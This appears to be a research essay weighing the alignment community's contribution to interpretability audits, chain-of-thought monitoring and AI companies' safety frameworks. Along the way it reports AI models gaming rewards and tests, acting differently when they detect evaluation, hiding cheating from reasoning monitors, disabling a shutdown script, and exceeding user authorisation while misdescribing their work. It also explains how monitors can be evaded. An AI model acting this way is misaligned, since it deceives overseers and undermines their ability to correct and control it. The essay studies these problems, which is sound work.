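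Anthropic and a group that included Lee Sharkey both applied SAEs to language models in 2023, adapting an existing technique from signal processing. Without Anthropic's team, the world would have had SAEs at about the same time. But alignment researchers were prominent in both groups, as they were in all three companies that built early RLHF chatbots, so the similar timing is weak evidence about what would have happened without the whole community. In that case, academics would probably have studied the internals of small models, and large companies might not have examined their own best models for many years.

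### A game with a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues taught the model about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it also began to exploit some that its training had never rewarded.

Four teams had to work out what was wrong with a model without being told. The three with access to its internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

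The sceptic in the forum debate objected that finding suspicious files in the training data hardly counts as detecting misalignment. Someone replied that the teams with SAEs had used them, and that only the team without SAEs had relied on searching the data. This is a fair defence of the teams, but it also means one team found the objective without SAEs. The game is evidence that auditors need access to more than a model's replies, but it is weaker evidence that they need any particular tool.

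The sceptic also compared the game to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, and later research supports the comparison. When developers implant a quirk by training a model on a narrow set of examples, the quirk tends to stand out in the activations, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may not. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a certain word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the model replies but appears nowhere in the conversation.

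### Audits before release

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model. The best-known use of interpretability in a system card is in the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got round this. The team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. They then subtracted that direction, called a steering vector, from the activations while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

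Without that work, Anthropic might have believed the first figure. More realistic tests could have served the same purpose, but Nanda and colleagues think it is very hard to make tests realistic enough, at least in the long run. They also warn that steering can have side effects, so some of the 8 per cent might have come from disturbing the model. After years of research, SAEs did no better here than a vector made from a single pair of prompts. The result is therefore a stronger argument for employing people who know how to work with a model's internals than for SAEs, the field's main tool.

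Other claims in system cards are harder to assess, such as recent claims that a model viewed getting round its permissions as legitimate, or knew that its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. Most such case studies don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Estimating enablement credit requires this comparison, because auditors without interpretability tools would have read the transcript instead.

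### Predicting what a model will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. Marks, who had led the auditing game, supervised the project. The result is more credible because Anthropic uses these tools and had little to gain from an unfavourable result.

A system called CHIVE samples 30 answers to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to see what makes the behaviour stop. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain some computer code. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so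 the original names had caused most of these errors.

A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict the results of such edits. It saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and gave the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it moved it by 15 or less. In some runs Opus had only the transcript. In others it could also query the model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools:

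- an SAE, which gave the 15 strongest features at each chosen point in the text
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary prose
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better instructions and settings for each tool, but that didn't improve the predictions either.

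The tools sometimes helped. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output indicated that Gemma was probably thinking of a random number between the minimum and the maximum, which pointed to the right cause. But misleading output in other cases cancelled out such successes. The tools usually picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output made that link explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

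Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest explanations, which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

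This is strong evidence about everyday mistakes but weaker evidence about audits. Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only a dollar or two, so nobody needs interpretability for behaviours like these. Auditors need it where no clean experiment exists, for instance to learn whether a model silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of their behaviours were simpler than those in system cards, and that sophisticated misbehaviour may be easier to find in the activations. They allowed the tools only to read activations, so the result doesn't count against steering, which worked on Sonnet 4.5. They advise treating causal claims that rest on these tools as no more than suggestive.

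### Work that has to happen in order

Interpretability has been slow because each step depended on the one before, as in the long pieces of work Soares imagined. Olah and others studied image networks until about 2020. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its results, starts in December 2021 with a mathematical framework for language models. In March 2022 it added a paper on a mechanism that lets models continue patterns from earlier in a text, and later that year one on small models built to study superposition. SAEs for language models followed in 2023, and Anthropic published its tracing of multi-step computations in 2025. Ten times as many researchers in 2021 could not have skipped straight to the work of 2025, because they didn't yet know that superposition was the problem to solve.

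In his 2025 essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Suppose the diagnostic tool is equally likely to be ready at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2035, and a research community brings that date forward by two years.

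| Need date (start of year) | Chance of being late without the speedup | Chance of being late with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | 100% |
| 2029 | 100% | 80% |
| 2032 | 60% | 20% |
| 2036 | 0% | 0% |

A two-year speedup lowers the chance of being late by 40 percentage points in the third row and not at all in the first. Amodei also wanted export controls on chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use part of it to work on interpretability. If that moved the need date from 2027 to 2029, neither the delay nor the research speedup alone would lower the chance of being late, but together they would lower it by 20 points.

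Forecasts of the need date have moved a lot. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that opinion reversed as he was finishing a programme on why everyone expected AGI later. In *AI #194*, from November 2026, thezvi reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline forecast had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027, but warned readers to be prepared for a fairly normal world in 2029 as well. The first two rows of the table therefore matter most now.

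Partial understanding can help, as it did in the steering of Sonnet 4.5, but the table treats a tool as either working or not. Amodei argues that every advance makes problems easier to find. Automation might also shorten the remaining steps, since AI agents already carry out some interpretability investigations.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully explain how models work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The team now chooses problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, tests its progress on concrete tasks, and tries the simplest methods first.

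The change came partly from its experience with SAEs, which took up much of its time in 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations, but they couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. SAEs were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

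In one investigation, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years. They are unsure when AGI will arrive, but they think two to five years is likely enough that they give special weight to research that would be useful by then. They would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research progresses faster with it. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now focuses more on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18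 months.

One critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another alignment researcher answered that most progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

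Interpretability researchers' turn to simpler methods makes sense if the need date is close, but it also changes the kind of credit the field can earn. Their work probably becomes more useful and also easier to replace, since any capable engineer might think of editing a prompt, while few people outside the alignment community would have spent years decomposing activations.

### Contingency and usefulness together

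RLHF was plainly useful, but companies would probably have adopted it or something similar before long. Interpretability is closer to the opposite case. To compare them, suppose RLHF prevents 1,000 harmful incidents a year, the community brought it forward by one year, and interpretability audits are used for 20 years.

| Case | Incidents prevented each year that the substitute would have missed | Years that depend on the community | Credit |
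|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 incidents |
| Audits that nobody else would have developed | 50 | 20 | 1,000 incidents |
| The same audits, if transcript readers would have caught 45 of the 50 | 5 | 20 | 100 incidents |
| The same audits, if companies would also have developed them five years later | 5 | 5 | 25 incidents |

An audit tool that prevents a twentieth as much harm as RLHF can earn the same credit if nobody else would have built it. But it earns much less if an auditor with only the transcript would have found most of the same problems, as CHIVE suggests they would for simple behaviour.

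These figures leave out the downsides of both RLHF and interpretability. RLHF may have brought powerful AI forward by weeks or months. Interpretability has also advanced capabilities, though not on the scale of ChatGPT. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several discoveries that led to better model designs. Interpretability has also taken up a lot of scarce talent. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models and 50 to 100 on SAEs and related methods, compared with 5 to 50 on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. If some interpretability researchers would otherwise have done more useful safety research, the field deserves less credit. An audit that wrongly clears a model could even do harm by leading a company to release it.

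The best argument for the field is that misbehaviour in future models may be much harder to see from outside. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it becomes so hard to see that audits of a model's internals prevent 500 incidents a year that nothing else would, and a 90 per cent chance that they prevent only the 5 in the table's third row. The expected number is 54.5 a year, or 1,090 over 20 years, and 1,000 of those come from the 10 per cent chance. One reason to take that chance seriously is that, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a transcript reader to find.

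## Model reasoning that humans can read

Much of what people can learn from reading a transcript comes from the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Companies trained models to write this text because it improves the models' answers. It also happens to be in more or less ordinary language, so a person or another AI system can read it and look for plans to cheat. Capability research produced this safeguard, and safety researchers can claim credit only for using it and keeping it usable.

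### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do in a row. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write out intermediate results as part of the calculation. For example, a model with 100 layers that does one step per layer can't solve a 300-step problem in a single pass. But it can write down an intermediate result after 100 steps, read it back in at the first layer and continue from there.

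Google researchers showed in 2022 that models do better at mathematics when their prompts contain examples of written-out reasoning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that GPT-4 was good enough at such reasoning for the company to start training it directly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that a project called RLSlow convinced OpenAI in mid-2023 that this training would scale.

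Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, so that overseers could judge only their behaviour. He thinks the field got lucky. Language models learn from human writing, so words were the easiest medium for them to reason in, and that would have been true without an alignment community. The engineers in Davidmanheim's quiet timeline also discover how to have models reason in words.

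### Catching a model that plans to cheat

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues on an agent that had to write code to pass a set of tests. During training, the agent found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program early with a signal of success. Its reasoning often made this explicit, with phrases like "Let's hack".

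Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such cheating. It caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions. GPT-4o was weaker than the model it was monitoring, and the full paper, *CoT Monitoring*, treats its success as an important result. Companies may one day need to oversee models more capable than any they trust.

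The reasoning is not a complete record, though. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers put a hint about the answer into a question. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time. But a model can copy a hint without needing to write down any calculation, so monitoring should work better on long and difficult tasks, where most of the serious harm from agents would probably occur.

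### What happens when training penalises bad reasoning

Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for bad plans by making a monitor's verdict on its reasoning part of the reward. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved, but with more, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, and the monitor could no longer detect the cheating. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning. A company that doesn't want customers to see the raw reasoning can have another model summarise it.

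Google later ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words the model used, dropped by 61 per cent. Solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

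If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, leaving 11 and then 46 unmentioned. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a big improvement, even though the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the omissions. However, these are two small runs, and the 26 per cent increase is based on features associated with cheating, not on confirmed cases.

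### What safety researchers added

Every engineer who worked on reasoning models could read the models' reasoning, but it took somebody with a different concern to treat that text as a means of oversight that the next design decision might destroy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made this case to the whole industry in July 2025 and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. The paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and several alignment organisations. Only two of them list a university, so academic ML safety has little claim to this contribution. Pachocki, one of the people whose decisions mattered most, is also an author, so either the argument had persuaded him before publication or he already agreed with it.

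Safety researchers also developed ways to measure the readable reasoning they wanted to preserve. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed for the answer). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studied how well monitoring works as models think for longer and with more training. Another OpenAI test checks whether models can change how they reason when asked. In March 2026, models were very bad at this, which OpenAI called good news because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't hide things in it.

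Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why measuring matters. According to Cheng, it controls its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because this test didn't exist yet.

The advice against penalising reasoning has become something like a norm. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, gives the popular version, which is to train only on a model's final output and never on whatever people use to tell if it is misbehaving. Google's October report takes nearly the same position. In passages quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company writes that it avoids training against its monitors and encourages the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent. When a monitor catches a model exploiting a flaw in a training task, Google can fix the task instead of penalising the reasoning.

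Companies do not always manage to follow the norm. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic, but adds that the company relied little on readable reasoning when it assessed its models' risks, so preserving it was not a top priority. The damage may also spread to later models, because a company that uses one model's reasoning to start training the next can pass on a habit of leaving things out. Yet people at both companies regarded these runs as mistakes. Without the norm, penalising a model for planning to cheat would have looked like good practice, and nobody would have had a reason to go back and check.

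### Learning to reason without writing

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning doesn't help if the model no longer needs to write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason unseen improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI tracks its logarithm,

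log-perplexity = average of −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI puts this at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean), that is a rise from 37 to 40 to more than 45 per cent. Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so companies are unlikely to give it up for the sake of oversight.

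Wang and colleagues found that some architecture changes also help models reason without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. With three passes through 100 layers, such a model could work through a 300-step problem without writing anything down.

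Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling the reasoning it writes. The news in March 2026 was good, but later results were worse. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's results for medium-length reasoning, in which GPT-5.5 followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

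Models that can hide something don't necessarily do so. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies, and Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report wider evidence that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

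Some of the loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose adding a training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If two outputs seem equally likely beforehand, the reader's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90 per cent likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits of information.

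Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models with reasoning that researchers had deliberately made less informative, in one case by training against a monitor, and all three improved. The method trains on the reasoning, which the popular version of the norm forbids, but it uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It is less clear what the method could do for a model that can finish a dangerous task without writing anything.

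### A safeguard that expires

Safety researchers hardly changed the date when readable reasoning arrived, so they earn almost no speedup credit for it. An earlier date might not have helped anyway. If capability researchers had produced reasoning models a year sooner, and models whose reasoning humans can't read had also come a year sooner, overseers would have had no extra time to use readable reasoning. Safety researchers can add years of use by starting to monitor sooner or by keeping the reasoning honest for longer.

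Let N be the need date, as in the gap formula, and R the date when companies start to monitor reasoning. Let C be the date when agents can do the damage without writing, and P the date when penalties would have taught them to leave the incriminating parts out. Then

years of protection = (the earlier of C and P) − (the later of N and R)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that a successor to this kind of monitoring will be ready in year 9, and that a firm norm keeps P out of the picture. The dates in the table are invented, and each refers to the start of the year.

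| | Expected progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become dangerous (N) | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| Companies monitor reasoning (R) | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Agents no longer need to write (C) | Year 8 | Year 5 |
| Successor ready | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| Years at risk before the successor | 5 | 7 |
| Years protected | 4 | 2 |

With faster progress, dangerous agents are in use for a year before anyone monitors their reasoning, and the reasoning stops being useful three years sooner. The time without protection grows from one year to five.

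What safety researchers can add also depends on the pace.

| Contribution | Years added, expected progress | Years added, faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts one year sooner | 0 | 1 |
| A norm, if penalties would have spoiled the reasoning in year 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A norm, if penalties would have spoiled it in year 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Agents need to write for one more year | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, at the expected pace of progress, all the protection comes from the norm, so it gets enablement credit for the whole safeguard. If progress is faster, it gets only a quarter as much credit, because agents soon stop needing to write out their reasoning, regardless of what companies do about penalties.

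Recent history shows some of both speedup and enablement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and has improved quickly since. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of the measurement. During those years, most of the gains came from training after pretraining, especially training models to reason in writing. Overseers may therefore have had readable reasoning for as long as they did partly because progress in pretraining had slowed.

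Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they reach a milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. In the first column of the example, a limit that delayed C from year 8 to year 9 would close the remaining gap. In the second column, the limit would have to hold for four years, and the year before monitoring began would still be unprotected.

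### Would developers have kept it readable anyway?

Developers have their own reasons to want readable reasoning, since it helps them find out why a model fails. Baker's agent was cheating on coding tests, which is a product defect as well as a warning about more capable models. Google calls monitoring the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques. Customers find the reasoning useful too. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes reading the raw reasoning to catch the model's misunderstandings, and objects that Google had replaced it with summaries. Customer demand wasn't enough to keep the raw reasoning visible to users, though Google's own staff could presumably still read it.

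This makes it likely that companies would have kept *some* readable reasoning even without safety researchers. The argument is weaker for penalties, because a developer who finds a plan to cheat while debugging a model wants to get rid of it. A penalty seems to do that at first, and Baker and colleagues found real benefits from a small amount of it.

Debugging also requires informative reasoning less often than oversight does. An engineer can rerun a few hundred failures with longer reasoning switched on, whereas a monitor meant to stop dangerous actions needs informative reasoning every time the agent acts. Producing that much reasoning costs money. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation. A company that serves millions of requests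 therefore has a reason to choose the larger model with shorter reasoning, even if its engineers would prefer more to read.

Engineers would probably have discovered the effect of penalties in time, because shortcuts that a model doesn't mention still produce broken code, and someone would eventually have compared two training runs as Google did. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, so speedup credit fits the discovery itself fairly well. Debugging seems less likely to have led rival companies to urge one another to keep reasoning transparent, since a company doesn't have to debug its competitors' models. The delay could also have had lasting effects. If two generations of models had been trained under a penalty, with each generation's reasoning used to train the next, removing the penalty might not have been enough to make the reasoning honest again.

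## Dangerous-capability tests and company safety frameworks

Filters, audits and readable reasoning can show that a model is dangerous, but the company still has to decide what to do about it. With a safety framework, the company makes part of that decision in advance. The framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company must have before it develops or releases such a model. If the protections are not ready, the company is supposed to wait. A framework can therefore make other safeguards arrive earlier and move the need date later.

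### From a threshold to a release decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, such as being able to guide someone with a basic scientific education through making a biological weapon. The company tests new models for this ability. It can start with quick tests, such as questions about laboratory methods, and move on to slower ones, such as trials that compare how novices do with and without the model's help. Testers have to work hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that underperforms in testing looks safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

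A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger protections. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed this kind of framework, gives two for the weapons example. The company must prevent users from getting the model's help with such weapons, and if it can't, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. It must also prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it can't, it should stop developing models with this ability until its security improves.

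The tests have to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Under Anthropic's first policy, the tests needed a safety margin, so that a model that passed could grow sixfold in scale without crossing the threshold. The company later conceded that its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely.

In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and companies tend to have more powerful models by the time such studies finish.

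### From September 2023 to state law

METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, published its proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper dated 30 September, suggested a related scheme in which a failed test at one developer would make the others pause similar work too.

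The three documents appeared within two weeks, but they were probably not independent inventions, because METR had been consulting several parties about these policies. METR credits much of the design to Paul Christiano, who had earlier led the work on RLHF. All three documents came from people worried about AI catastrophes, so we can't infer much from them about when anyone else would have had the idea. The tests were also not new, since several companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for the ability to copy themselves. METR and Anthropic added a commitment about what would happen if a model failed.

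OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Part of this has since become law through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice, under which the largest developers are expected to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

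Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform the laws. Anthropic has obvious reasons to say this, but thezvi gives the policy the same credit in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise hostile review, which is more convincing.

### Promises that companies have loosened

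Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

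The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds nonbinding public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.3 followed in May.

Anthropic had dropped smaller commitments earlier. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need the third level, in May 2025, the company had set rough thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic had also narrowed its third-level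 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version by someone involved in it, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. METR's proposal also let a company keep going if its rivals' work was dangerous enough, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025, which 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* paraphrases as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

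These exceptions were part of the frameworks from the beginning, which weakens the charge of betrayal but also makes the frameworks less valuable. The exceptions apply when a rival is about to overtake a company, which is when the company is most tempted to skip a protection.

### What would have filled the place

Without the alignment community, AI companies would still have tested their products for the faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, insults and deleted files. Like the weapons filters, tests of whether a model helps with weapons would have depended on a cautious legal department or a government request.

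Business customers would also have wanted security certificates, as they do from other software suppliers. The audits for these certificates check how a company controls access to its systems, so they would have made model weights somewhat harder to steal. But they would not have tied the required level of security to a model's abilities.

Government licensing is the most demanding substitute, but in other industries it has often come only after a disaster. In 1938, the year after a liquid antibiotic killed about 100 people, the United States began requiring drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. Licensing can also fail. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, even though aircraft need government certification.

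A more encouraging case in the same article is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on precautions for new techniques for combining DNA before any accident had happened. They required stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. Anthropic later modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels for dangerous microbes. Any official who had dealt with a biology laboratory could therefore have drawn on the idea of requiring stricter protection for greater danger. But the scientists at Asilomar were not competing for customers, and according to the article, commercial rivals would probably not show the same restraint.

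Recent events suggest that governments would have stepped in eventually. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). If it would have done so without the community's work, the community's frameworks came almost three years before the government action that would have replaced them. But officials who had never heard of dangerous-capability tests might not have known which models to worry about.

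The last possibility is that nothing would have replaced these tests and frameworks. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks in early 2025, around the deadline set at the Seoul summit, which suggests they would not have written them without outside pressure. Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months.

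This is weak evidence. Most of these companies were behind the leaders, so they had fewer dangerous abilities to test for and more to lose by waiting. They could also see that others were already writing frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employed alignment researchers while they led the field, so nobody has seen how a leading company without such researchers would behave. The most likely substitute is probably ordinary testing and security certificates for several years, followed by government controls after a frightening incident.

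### A model withheld and a training run postponed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it did worse than its predecessor in some safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always accurately describe what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

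The decision shows that a test can stop a release, which rarely happens at a major developer. It is weaker evidence for the alignment community's influence, because paying customers also dislike agents that exceed their permissions and misreport their work. Jain described a standard of conduct, not a threshold for a dangerous ability. The wait was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

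Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

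Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy earlier that month, so the policy may have contributed. But Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to pause nine months before the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders influence its decisions than that a written threshold does.

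Outsiders cannot check how long the delay was. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The article still accepts that the company did delay something, because its share prospectus had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also mentions that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

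Postponing a model's training delays more risks than postponing its release does. Holding Mythos back kept it from people who would have misused it, but the model already existed, so someone could have stolen it and it could have misbehaved inside the company. Delaying pretraining would have postponed those risks too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap that partly reflects this point, stating that policies against deploying dangerous models may need to be accompanied by something that addresses the pace of research.

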